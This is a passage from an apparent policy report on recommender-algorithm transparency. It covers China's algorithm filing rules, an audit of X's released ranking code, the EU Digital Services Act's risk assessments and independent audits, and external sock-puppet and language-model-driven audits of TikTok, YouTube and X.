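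China's provisions on recommendation algorithms took effect on 1 March 2022 and combine public explanation with a confidential filing. Article 16 of the *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), as translated by Stanford's DigiChina project, requires companies to tell users clearly that they use such algorithms and to publicise the algorithms' basic principles, purposes and main mechanisms. Article 24 also requires a filing from services with "public opinion properties" or the capacity for "social mobilization". These services must file within 10 working days of starting and report changes to the filed information within 10 working days. The filing includes the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and the text the company intends to publish. If the documents are complete, the authorities have 30 working days to issue a filing number, which the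 company must display with a link to the public entry.

The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, released the first thirty entries in August 2022. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, found that a public entry was usually a single page with six short answers. The entry for "hot search" on Weibo, a microblogging platform, amounted to this:

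popularity = (search + discussion + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate coefficient

The description gave no value for the coefficient and no way to calculate the three kinds of popularity. Sheehan and Du remark that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could essentially have guessed the description.

The regulator receives more information. Sheehan and Du worked out from screenshots in the register's user manual that companies must name every dataset they used to train the model, give its source, state whether the inputs include biometric or other personal information, and upload a security self-assessment. Filing doesn't appear to give the government direct access to code, although some observers had believed it did. Officials may also struggle to understand what they receive. In one reported meeting, employees of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart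 Douyin, resorted to metaphors and simplified language to explain their systems.

Platforms that fail to file or that file false materials face a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, which is trivial for a large platform. The authorities can also suspend updates to the service. Platforms may have a stronger incentive to file properly than the fine alone provides. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* describes a disagreement over how the register works for generative AI. Sheehan has written that regulators came to treat registration more like licensing, while the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers who say that many firms now only have to register.

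Several companies have since published accounts of their algorithms, around a government campaign that ran from November 2024 to February 2025, according to the state-run newspaper Global Times. Douyin says on its website that its algorithms track likes, follows, shares and viewing time to predict what users want (Feng, *ByteDance-owned Douyin sheds light on recommendation algorithm amid regulatory pressure*). In August 2025 Beijing's internet regulator reported that it had told major platforms to publish the rationale, objectives and mechanisms of their algorithms, and it now displays these explanations on its own WeChat account (MLex, 2025).

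The Weibo and Douyin descriptions are about as vague to an ordinary reader as TikTok's. The confidential part of the filing is the better model, but the Chinese government also uses these rules to control speech. Article 6 requires recommenders to uphold "mainstream value orientations", and officials decide what counts as a security risk. Another country could require the same filing without using it to control speech, but it would have to limit what officials may demand after reading it.

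### What X's published code leaves out

Source code is the hardest test of disclosure because it seems to leave the least room for vague language. When X first released part of its code in March 2023, Musk said outsiders would be able to determine "with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". Bekavac and Mayer (November 2026) published an audit of the roughly 615,000-line version that X released in September 2025.

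They used X's public statements to list the components that mattered or had recently changed. They then started from the code that assembles the "For You" timeline and traced each decision back to whatever produced it, ignoring code that the current feed never calls. Each trace ended either inside the published code or at something X had not released.

Bekavac and Mayer sorted the components into four classes:

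| Class | What an outsider can learn | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I. Fully inspectable | The logic and its settings | Posts older than 48 hours are dropped |
| II. Parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values in use | A multiplier for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, 0.75 by default |
| III. Interface only | That the code calls a service, and what comes back | Labels that X's language model, Grok, attaches to posts |
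| IV. Opaque | A name | The table of "evergreen" posts, which get extra routes into feeds |

They also traced how the system would score a single post, a reply by someone who pays for a blue checkmark, for a user who doesn't follow that person. The code shows that the reply must be under 48 hours old and that the model's predictions draw on a record that includes the checkmark. By default, the system then multiplies the score by 0.75 because the post is a reply and by 0.75 again because the user doesn't follow the author, which leaves about 56% of the original score. The code doesn't show whether the checkmark raises or lowers the predictions, or how much each prediction counts toward the score. All 30 ranking weights default to zero in the published code, which would make the weighted sum zero for every post, and X sets the real values elsewhere.

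Bekavac and Mayer found 13 such dead ends, where running code depends on something missing from the release:

| Missing material | Dead ends | What outsiders can't determine |
|---|---|---|
| Two ranking models, the service for interest-similarity scores, and the settings and data behind reputation scores | 4 | How posts earn their scores |
| Grok's prompts and model, its label definitions and its topic codes | 3 | What makes a post "spam", "low quality" or politically "left" |
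| The evergreen table, the evergreen video index, the source of three types of verification flag, and the product behind a video carousel | 4 | Who or what gets special treatment, and why |
| The ranking weights in use, and the switches for Grok and other components | 2 | Which behaviour X rewards, and which parts of the code run at all |

The release still revealed a good deal. The 2023 code boosted accounts with a blue checkmark, multiplying their scores by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. Those boosts no longer run, but the checkmark is now one of the model's inputs, so any advantage it still brings is harder to see. According to a comment in the code, Grok's political labels don't affect recommendations, and the published code is consistent with that. But the system can log how many left-leaning and right-leaning posts it showed each user, and outsiders can't see whether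 X has switched this on or who uses the logs.

Partial releases can also mislead. Bekavac and Mayer found 36 references to missing parameters in old code that the feed no longer uses. That code includes filters against posts from "competitor" accounts, and a journalist who found them might have wrongly reported that X was suppressing its rivals.

The audit covers only what X published, and outsiders cannot confirm that this is what X runs. Musk said in 2023 that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours, but the repository has had only two substantive updates since its first release. Bekavac and Mayer did not examine the separate, rewritten version that X published in January 2026. If the weights that Malk read in the August 2026 code are the values X uses, they would fill one of the most important gaps.

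### The case against disclosure

Companies object that people will game whatever they publish. Malk's advice to chase copied links shows that this happens, but the danger depends on what the platform reveals. If it reveals that replies count for more than likes, it will get more posts begging for replies, which is a nuisance. Revealing exactly what its spam filter tolerates is more dangerous, because coordinated spammers can then stay just inside the limit. The risk of gaming is therefore a good reason to give spam thresholds only to regulators, but a weaker reason to hide ranking weights, which marketers try to infer anyway.

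Trade secrecy is also an argument about who should see the information. *Data, algorithms added to trade secret regulations* (Zhang, 2026) reports that China extended explicit trade secret protection to algorithms in June 2026. China's recommendation rules already require officials to keep any commercial secrets they learn confidential. The DSA lets regulators demand that very large platforms explain the design and logic of their recommenders. Outsiders can't judge whether a particular omission from X's code protects a real secret, but a regulator could require the company to justify it.

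A stronger objection is that nobody reads these notices. Article 27 puts the explanation in the terms and conditions, which few people study. If the aim is to help users protect themselves, a control beside the feed would probably do more than another page of text. But a notice with very few readers can still be useful if some of them are journalists, researchers or sellers who will test its claims. Reading also takes less effort than it used to. Bekavac and Mayer used Anthropic's Claude models to trace references through X's code, then verified every claim about the code themselves.

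### What a useful duty would contain

The public should get the list of behaviours the system predicts, the weights in use and a dated log of significant changes. To settle what "most significant" means, the law could require platforms to report, for each signal, how much of a typical feed's top ten would change without it. This figure would mean more to a lay reader than a weight, and it would reflect how often the behaviour occurs.

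Regulators should also receive moderation thresholds, a description of the training data, and the prompts, definitions and error rates for labels that a language model assigns. Bekavac and Mayer recommend releasing most of this label information, along with the parameter values in use and a list of the code that is live. They also want each release to stay current with the system X runs. Even with Grok's prompts and weights, an auditor who reran the model on the same post might get a different label, so platforms should store the labels they used.

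To make its explanation checkable, a platform could keep a random sample of the feeds it served, with each candidate post's predictions, labels and final score. An inspector could recompute the order from the declared weights and compare it with the order in the feed. If the platform gives reasons for showing individual posts, the inspector could use the same records to check whether those reasons are true. A false explanation should be penalized more heavily than an incomplete one, because otherwise companies would be safest publishing something vague.

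## Risk assessments and mandatory independent audits

Outside firms already audit each very large platform's compliance with the DSA once a year, but the platform chooses and pays them. The audit comes near the end of a yearly cycle that begins with the platform assessing the harm its own service might do.

### One yearly cycle

Article 34 of the DSA, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022), requires the company to identify and assess the systemic risks that come from its service's design, its algorithms or the way people use it. A video platform might list the risk that its recommender keeps serving diet videos to users with eating disorders, then estimate how likely and how severe the harm is. The company must carry out this assessment at least once a year, and also before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks. Albert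 (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, gives TikTok as an example of a company that overlooked the duty to assess risks before a launch. TikTok ended up withdrawing a rewards programme, TikTok Lite, from the EU.

Article 35 then requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against each risk, which can include changing the recommender. The law firm Slaughter and May says that the two articles "rely on self-incrimination". A company that describes a risk candidly gives evidence to the regulator that may fine it, so it has a reason to keep the description general.

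Next, the company hires an auditor at its own expense. Article 37, which the compliance company Prighter reproduces in *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires the company to give the auditor access to its data and premises and to answer questions. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets binding rules for these audits, also requires the company to hand over a description of its internal controls and the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance before the work starts.

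If the result is not fully positive, the auditor adds recommendations, and the company has one month to write an "audit implementation report" on how it will respond. The company may reject a recommendation if it gives reasons and describes any alternative measures it has taken.

Article 42 requires the company to publish the risk assessment, the audit and its response to the audit, without confidential material, within three months of receiving the audit (EUR-Lex gives a summary). The feed has often changed by the time the public reads these documents. The first audits covered August 2023 to June 2024 and came out at the end of 2024.

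The European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together the national regulators, also publishes a yearly overview of the most prominent risks across platforms. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticises the first overview for largely compiling what others had already reported.

### What an opinion means

For each obligation, the auditor reaches a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". "Positive with comments" still means the company complied. Each conclusion requires a "reasonable level of assurance", which the European Commission defines as high but not absolute. The auditor then gives an overall opinion, which is negative if any conclusion is negative.

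This rule makes the overall opinion nearly useless for comparing platforms. In KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), 19 of 23 services had a negative overall opinion in 2025, although only 6% of the conclusions on individual obligations were negative. If an audit covered 50 obligations and each had an independent 6% chance of a negative conclusion, about 95% of platforms would get a negative overall opinion (1 − 0.94⁵⁰).

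Under the Commission's rules, auditors should base their compliance criteria on the company's own benchmarks. According to Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater*, the final version of the rules dropped any suggestion that auditors could substitute their own criteria, a change that many audit firms and platforms had requested. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) found that EY, when auditing Facebook, copied the text of the law and added Meta's definitions of unclear terms. EY's contract with Meta stated that EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation.

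Holznagel argues that such an audit tests compliance with the company's reading of the law, not with the law itself, as Article 37 requires. That is a fair reading of Article 37, but the Commission's rules undercut it by requiring an auditor who doubts a benchmark, but finds that the company met it, to answer "positive with comments".

The benchmarks are still worth reading. Facebook defines "timely" handling of a user's complaint as within 72 hours. It counts a user as "frequently" posting illegal content from the seventh violation in a year, when the penalty is a 24-hour block in the country concerned.

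### Methods made for ledgers

Audit firms carried out the first DSA audits under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than audits of past financial statements. Solarova and colleagues list the five techniques the standard takes from financial auditing. All the examples below except the first are hypothetical.

| Technique | What the auditor does | Example for a recommender |
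|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Examines documents, settings or code | EY compared YouTube's model documentation and code with the parameters YouTube had published (Holznagel) |
| Observation | Watches staff carry out a procedure | Watching an engineer seek approval for a new ranking weight |
| Inquiry | Questions people who know the system | Asking who can override a limit on repetitive content |
| Confirmation | Gets evidence directly from a third party | Asking a survey company whether its satisfaction figures match the platform's |
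| Re-performance | Repeats a procedure independently | Recomputing the order of a stored feed from the declared weights |

These techniques work well for financial records. Suppose a company requires two signatures on every payment above €10,000. The auditor can pull forty payments from different months and check who signed each one. The procedure will work the same way next month unless somebody changes it.

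Suppose an auditor opens a video app in March, presses "not interested" on several diet videos and sees them disappear. By May, the model has been retrained on newer viewing data, and the company is testing a different ranking on 5% of its users. The button may now do very little, which even a perfect check in March could not have revealed.

Solarova and colleagues consider this limit inherent in traditional auditing, which seems too strong. The Commission's rules require each audit to cover the whole period since the last one and to use samples that represent it. They also mention system logs, simulated environments, data scraping and adversarial tests as possible methods. With a random sample of stored feeds from the whole year, an auditor could rerun the ranking much as they would check the payments.

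Auditors have to test an algorithm only if they have "reasonable doubts" about compliance or decide that a test is necessary. Holznagel thinks whistleblowers, journalists and researchers have already given any auditor of a recommender enough reason for doubt. EY stated in its report on YouTube that it gave no opinion or assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements about TikTok and LinkedIn.

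### One rule, several tests

Solarova and colleagues read the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, about 180 pages in all, and compared how the auditors checked compliance with three duties.

| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users choose and change recommender options (Article 27(3)) | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | Checked that the options existed and were easy to reach | Could not establish that the options worked throughout the period |
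| Show no profile-based advertisements to users who are minors "with reasonable certainty" (Article 28(2)) | Reported validating how YouTube separates minors from adults, but gave no accuracy figure | Accepted the age that users had stated. Meta shows minors no advertisements | Left TikTok's ability to determine age unexamined |
| Target no advertisements using sensitive data, such as health (Article 26(3)) | Checked that advertisers cannot select sensitive categories | Noted that a contract made others responsible for the data in a campaign | Tested that the system blocks advertisements with banned keywords |

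EY applied a different test to YouTube than to Meta's platforms under the same article, so differences between auditing firms do not fully explain the differences between audits. Its test of YouTube was better because it examined what the recommender did, though EY did not report how much the recommendations changed or for how long. The reports on Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical, though the services differ.

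KPMG was more open about the limits of its TikTok audit, writing that it "could not obtain sufficient evidence to assess all the changes" to the recommender systems. According to Solarova and colleagues, TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG admitted such limits, while other platforms received positive ones despite comparable difficulties. One KPMG audit is too few to establish a pattern, but auditors have a bad incentive if looking harder gives their client a worse result. Under the Commission's rules, a negative conclusion requires high confidence that the company broke the law, so an auditor who lacks evidence should give no conclusion and explain why.

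The researchers saw only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential annexes may describe more thorough testing. But the inconsistency extends beyond these three duties. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares eight platforms on a rule about disclosing paid promotion by influencers. Auditors found all eight compliant, although they interpreted the rule differently.

### What the audits caught and missed

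Reported audit results have improved. By KPMG's count, positive conclusions rose from 72% in the 2024 reports to 79% in the 2025 reports, and negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. On the recommender articles, between 13% and 25% of conclusions were negative in 2024, depending on the paragraph. In 2025 none were, although auditors still commented that many platforms gave too little detail about how they weight their signals.

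KPMG, which audits platforms itself, describes this as steady improvement. Better compliance may explain the change, but the set of platforms also grew and two of them changed auditor. Results for a single service can also vary sharply between years. Wikipedia had no negative conclusions in 2024 but the highest share of negative conclusions of any service in 2025. KPMG applied the auditor's conclusion on each article to every duty within it, which may account for part of that jump.

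Systemic risks are harder to audit. In 2025, auditors gave 30% of services a positive conclusion on the duty to mitigate these risks, 43% a positive conclusion with comments and 9% a negative one. They reached no conclusion on the other 17%. Albert reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors had mostly checked procedures, such as whether the company had documented its assessment and linked each risk to a measure. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer policies on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment, but did not say whether any particular feature should have had one.

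The Commission's rules require an auditor to analyse whether a company's measures are effective, including by comparing how the company dealt with each risk before and after introducing them. A count of actions doesn't show whether the measures work. TikTok stated in its 2026 assessment that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but Scott and Jahangir (2026) point out in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that it was unclear whether this was all the synthetic content on the platform.

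Auditors have often said the least about the platforms that worried the Commission most. The European Contact Group, an industry coalition whose members include EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, advised auditors that in many cases they should not reach a conclusion on an obligation the Commission was already investigating. It argued that the Commission may have important evidence the auditor hasn't seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. In the first round of audits, auditors withheld conclusions on systemic risks for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

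Article 37 lets an auditor explain why it could not reach an opinion. But EY wrote that Meta had cooperated fully and placed no limits on the audit, so it is hard to accept that EY could not reach one. By EY's logic, no auditor could ever reach a conclusion, because someone else might always know more.

On 3 December 2026, the European Commission took the provisional view that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements, which had received billions of views in the EU (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta had identified the risk, but the risk stayed largely unchanged across the company's first four yearly assessments. The Commission said Meta had not adequately examined recurring scam tactics, such as AI-generated images of public figures endorsing investments, and lacked adequate measures to detect fake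 accounts set up to post scams in bulk.

Meta can still contest the finding. If it stands, Meta will have completed four yearly cycles without reducing the risk. The Commission opened its case in April 2024, during the first audit period, and EY then reached no conclusion on Meta's assessment or mitigation of risks for Facebook. Similarly, KPMG skipped these duties when it audited TikTok, and the Commission later took the view that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as night-time scrolling (Matheson).

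A favourable audit can also be a poor guide to what the regulator will find. The pornography site Stripchat was the only service with a fully positive audit in 2025. In March 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that Stripchat and three other pornography sites had not assessed the risks to minors thoroughly enough (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission finds that Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos are not complying*). The sites let users confirm that they were adults with a single click (Euronews, 2026). Stripchat's auditor may have applied a less strict standard, because the Commission published its guidelines on protecting minors only in July 2025, and under them a user's own declaration of age is no longer enough (Compact, *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*).

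Pornhub's auditor, FTI Consulting, came closer to the Commission's view. In its 2026 assessment, Pornhub again refused to introduce age checks across its site, arguing that they would push people towards less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. FTI rejected that argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Some 2026 reports had not appeared when Scott and Jahangir surveyed that year's reports on 1 December, so it is too early to compare this round with the last two.

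### Can an auditor be independent of its client?

Article 37 bars a firm from auditing a platform if it has sold the company related non-audit services in the previous 12 months, and bars it from selling any for 12 months after the audit. The firm can't audit the same company under the article for more than ten years in a row, and its fee can't depend on the result. These conditions don't prevent a company from replacing an auditor whose findings it dislikes.

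X changed auditor after a critical report. FTI Consulting, which audited the company in the first round, did not follow the industry's usual position and was the only auditor to reach negative conclusions on systemic risk. It found basic gaps in how X had assessed the influence of its recommender, moderation, advertising and use of data. X leaves some borderline posts up but limits their reach. X counted this policy only as a safeguard, and FTI objected that leaving the posts up could also create risk.

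X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the Commission's open investigation and the chance that it would disagree with FTI. X then hired BDO, which withheld conclusions on the duties under investigation. In KPMG's count of the 2025 reports, X had no negative conclusion on any obligation. Albert raises the possibility of "audit capture", in which auditors come to depend on the companies they are supposed to scrutinise.

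However, there is evidence that an audit firm can be paid by a platform and still reach conclusions the platform dislikes. Pornhub kept FTI as its auditor after one failing grade and received another. Of the 19 services in both the 2024 and 2025 audit rounds, 17 kept their auditor, and most of them had received at least one negative conclusion.

Auditors seem to reach negative conclusions most readily where the facts are easy to check. The duty with the most negative conclusions in 2025, at 43%, was to notify people promptly of decisions about content they had reported and to explain how to appeal. An auditor can check compliance from a sample of notices and dates. Finding that a recommender harms public health takes judgement, and the client can dispute the finding indefinitely. An auditor who wants to keep the contract has a motive to be lenient on such questions, and room to do so.

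Platform funding is only part of the problem. Under the present rules, a publicly funded auditor would still start from the company's benchmarks and could decide that no algorithm needed testing.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it would improve | What it would leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter compulsory rotation | Auditor and client have less time to grow comfortable with each other | The platform still picks the next auditor and may pick a gentler one, as X's change shows |
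| Public funding | The auditor no longer depends on the client's fee | Weak criteria and thin testing. Article 37 would have to change, because it makes platforms pay |
| Required test methods | Results become comparable, and auditors can't limit themselves to paperwork | The platform's choice of auditor. Companies may also prepare for a test they know |
| Auditors appointed by a regulator | The platform can't replace a critic | A shortage of qualified firms, since EY, Deloitte and KPMG did 17 of the first 19 audits |

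Required tests are the best place to start. Article 37 lets the Commission set audit methods through its own rules, without a new law. To test whether platforms meet their duty to let users change the recommender, it could tell every auditor to switch an option on a set of test accounts and report what share of recommendations changed after a day and after four weeks. Running such accounts well takes specialized skill. Solarova and colleagues warn that rigid standards may not fit different platforms or keep up with new algorithms, so the required test should be a minimum. Auditors should also vary the accounts and dates to make it harder for a company to prepare.

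The Commission could also state that an open investigation into compliance with a duty is no reason for auditors to withhold a conclusion on it. Holznagel wants auditors to stop skipping these duties, and an auditor could add to its conclusion that the Commission may have further evidence.

Rotation would work better with a fixed term. Under a three-year contract that the platform could not end early, an auditor who criticised the platform in the first report would still write the next two. Having a regulator appoint the auditor would go further and probably require a change in the law, but it would be most valuable for the platforms already under investigation. The Commission is reviewing the DSA and must finish by November 2027. *EU's Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise* (Scott, 2026) reports that the Commission opened a six-week call for evidence on 4 December 2026,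 so anyone who wants these changes can ask for them now.

### A checklist for reading an audit report

- **Which duties have no conclusion?** Look first at Articles 28, 34 and 35, and check whether the auditor lacked evidence or was deferring to an investigation.
- **How did the platform do on each obligation?** Skip the overall opinion, and read the comments attached to positive conclusions.
- **Whose definition did the auditor use?** A positive conclusion on "timely" action means little until you know whether the company chose 72 hours or 72 days.
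- **What did the auditor do to the live service?** "Inspected" may mean that someone read a document. A useful test description gives the number of accounts, the countries and the dates.
- **Does the evidence cover the whole period?** The report should explain how the auditor dealt with changes to the ranking during the year.
- **Did the risk fall?** Look for a measure of harm or exposure before and after the company acted, with a denominator.
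- **Does the auditor disclaim the algorithms?** In EY's report on YouTube, the statement is under "Inherent limitations", far from the conclusions on recommenders.
- **What happened to last year's recommendations?** Read the company's implementation report alongside the audit, and check whether it has changed auditor since.
- **Do outsiders disagree?** Compare the conclusions with regulators' findings and independent tests from the same months.

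## Testing a recommender from outside

Anyone who can open an account can test a recommender. A behavioural audit needs no contract with the platform or access to its offices, so outsiders can use one to check what a company tells its own auditors. But the platform can shut down the test accounts, and Solarova and colleagues warn that small choices, such as session length, can change the conclusions.

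### Designing the test

Suppose a regulator suspects that a video app floods teenagers with harmful diet videos once they show an interest. Testers first need a question they can answer using only test accounts. They could ask whether, in Italy this month, a 13-year-old's account that watches every diet video to the end gets a larger share of harmful videos than an identical account that skips them. Before collecting any data, they should write down the question, their definition of "harmful" and the planned analysis.

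Next, auditors build the profiles, which researchers call sock puppets. Each needs its own device or browser session, email address, declared age and language, and the two groups should differ only in the behaviour under test. Most audits first give the accounts some history, for instance by searching for a topic and watching 25 videos about it. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) copied one TikTok account's viewing history onto several new accounts by replaying the phone app's network traffic. They then had some of the new accounts press "not interested" on videos about the topic while others skipped them. The button usually worked better than skipping. But when accounts started watching the topic again, it came to dominate many of their feeds, more often for cooking and fitness than for sports betting. Auditors could use the same design to test whether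 a platform's feed controls work.

A script controls how long each test account watches, what it likes and when it pauses, but testers also need to check that the platform registers these actions. For *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues requested their test accounts' data under EU privacy law. The viewing histories were almost complete, but for most accounts the likes and follows made through the website were missing. Testers who relied on those actions could conclude that liking has no effect when the recommender never received the likes.

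Platforms infer location from the IP address, so testers usually route each account through a server in the right country. Some of the servers that Mosnar and colleagues rented turned out to be somewhere else. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, avoided this problem by using machines physically located there. Both groups of accounts should run at the same hours, so that a news event or new trend affects them equally.

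People or software then label the videos, ideally without knowing which group each came from, and the testers compare the groups. The testers also need two accounts that behave identically, to measure how much feeds differ by chance. When Mosnar and colleagues ran such a pair, the hashtags in the two feeds were only 10% similar on average. Without that baseline, a tester could easily mistake these chance differences for personalisation. Finally, the testers repeat everything with new accounts.

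### How many accounts a test needs

Suppose the testers want to tell a 5% rate of harmful videos from a 10% rate. They want an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, and accept a 5% risk of finding one when there is none. For two rates p₁ and p₂, the number of independent videos needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where 7.85 is the constant for those two error rates. Here n = 7.85 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025, or about 432.

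Videos in one feed aren't independent, though. An account that gets one diet video is likelier to get another, so the hundredth video adds less information than the first. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of videos per account and ρ is the correlation between videos in the same account. With 100 videos per account and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95. Each group then needs 432 × 5.95 ≈ 2,570 videos, or 26 accounts.

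Longer sessions barely reduce the number of accounts a test needs. If each account watches 500 videos, the design effect rises to 25.95 and each group still needs 23 accounts. Even with unlimited videos, each group would need 22. A tester with a fixed budget should therefore pay for more accounts before paying for longer sessions.

The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption, and a pilot should replace it with an estimate. In *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, Saffari and Pierri (2026) found that allowing for differences between accounts hardly widened their margins of error in sessions that included searches. That is encouraging, but they used only three accounts for each combination of country and age, which is a weak basis for judging how much accounts vary. They couldn't make the same check for ordinary scrolling because they had not recorded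 which account saw which video.

### Simulated accounts, donated data and browser tools

Simulated accounts are one of three ways to study a recommender without the company's help.

| Method | What it can show | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated accounts | Whether one signal, such as a declared age or a longer viewing time, changes the feed | The accounts are usually new and don't behave like people |
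| Data donated by real users | What people actually saw and did, sometimes over years | Researchers can't vary anything, and volunteers may be unusual |
| Browser tools that record or re-rank a feed | What a real user's feed contained, and how a different order affects that user | They miss phone apps, and mostly work with posts the platform has already sent |

In the EU, users can request their history from a platform and pass it to researchers, who can use it to check whether automated test accounts behave like real users. Mosnar and colleagues cite a study of real TikTok histories in which people left most videos unfinished, whereas many test accounts watch every video to the end.

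Of the three, only browser tools can measure an effect on a person, as Piccardi and colleagues did when they moved hostile posts down X feeds. They suit TikTok poorly because about two thirds of its traffic comes from mobile devices. They also depend on the browser's maker. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, describe how Google redesigned Chrome's rules for extensions. Extensions could once inspect and change network traffic as it arrived, but now they must declare their filtering rules in advance. The change mainly hurt ad blockers, and Firefox kept the older system, but a research tool could lose a function it needs in the same way.

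### TikTok in the 2024 US election

*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether TikTok treated new Democratic and Republican users alike. The researchers opened 21 new accounts each week for 27 weeks. In each of New York, Texas and Georgia, three accounts watched up to 400 videos from Democratic-aligned channels and three watched Republican-aligned ones. Three more in Georgia watched neither. For the next six days, the accounts watched whatever the For You feed showed them, ten videos at a time, pausing for an hour between batches to avoid detection.

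*Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, written by the team itself, reports that the accounts ran on Samsung phones with falsified GPS positions. The team routed their traffic through servers it hosted itself, because TikTok might have recognised a commercial service. The team factory-reset every phone after each run.

Three language models voted on whether each video was political and which party it supported or attacked. Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content favouring their own side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content from the opposing side, most of it attacks on Democrats. Anti-Democratic videos made up 14.2% of what Democratic accounts saw, while anti-Republican videos made up 5.8% of what Republican accounts saw.

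To check whether popularity explained the Republican skew in TikTok's feed, the researchers built 48 models that picked videos using public measures such as likes, comments, shares and followers. None produced as large a Republican lean as the real feed, and most produced a Democratic one. But the models couldn't include viewing time, which matters a great deal to TikTok's recommender, because it isn't public. The preprint, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), estimates that a hidden engagement measure could explain the skew only if its partisan gap were 98 times the gap in likes. If the gap in likes was tiny, a gap 98 times as large may still be plausible.

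The starting videos also differed in source, with the Republican ones coming more often from independent creators and the Democratic ones more often from officeholders. TikTok may have more to offer someone who likes independent creators, whatever their politics. Only 323 of the 567 runs met the team's standards, and only 23% of the recommended videos had the English transcripts needed for labelling, though a sample of the others had a similar partisan mix. The audit is good evidence that the feed treated the two kinds of new account differently in 2024, but much weaker evidence about why. The researchers don't claim that TikTok did it on purpose.

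### YouTube with and without its recommendations

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) combined bots with real people's browsing histories to separate YouTube's influence from viewers' own choices. The histories came from a Nielsen panel that recorded the desktop browsing of 87,988 Americans. The team picked 125 sequences of 120 videos each, mostly from heavy viewers of far-right channels.

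Four bots watched the same 60 videos from a real person's viewing history, so YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in that history. The other three followed YouTube's suggestions: the top video in the sidebar, a random one from the sidebar, or a random one from the homepage. On average, these three bots watched less partisan videos than the real person had, and the gap was largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right material.

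In another experiment, bots watched 30 far-right videos and then switched to videos from a moderate viewer's history. Far-right suggestions disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 more videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

The comparison is cleverer than most, but the recommender had already influenced the real histories, because those viewers had been choosing from YouTube's suggestions, perhaps for years. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that YouTube was pushing committed partisans further, but little evidence of how they became committed. The team also tested only YouTube as it was in early 2023, using bots that ran at high speed on desktop computers.

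### Accounts run by language models

Simple bots follow rules such as "like every video with this hashtag". In several audits published in 2026, a language model instead reads each post and decides what a particular kind of person would do.

Morosini, Cen and colleagues ran 1,120 such accounts on X for 24 days, starting on election day in November 2024 (*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, 2026). They wrote 14 personas based on census data and a survey of political types, and gave each persona 80 accounts. OpenAI's GPT-4o chose whether to like a post, follow its author, read the replies or move on. Each account used both the algorithmic and chronological feeds.

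| Type of post | Share of chronological feed | Change in algorithmic feed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +14.4% to +69.7% |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +23.7% to +41.6% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +15.8% to +31.9% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% | −14.6% to +2.1% |

The changes are relative, so toxic posts rose from 3.9% of the feed to about 5.4%. The rise came from left-leaning accounts, whose algorithmic feeds contained 80% more toxic posts than their chronological ones, while right-leaning accounts had no significant change. The rightward tilt fits what Gauthier and colleagues found with real users of X. However, X also partly shaped the chronological baseline, because the language model chose whom to follow from a list of accounts that X suggested.

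All 80 accounts of a persona followed the same instructions, so the researchers could also vary only the details visible to X, such as the declared birth date. On average, changing the apparent age, gender or location made little difference. Effects on particular personas were significant in 26 of 252 tests, compared with about 13 expected by chance. X may treat some groups differently, but these results don't reliably show which ones.

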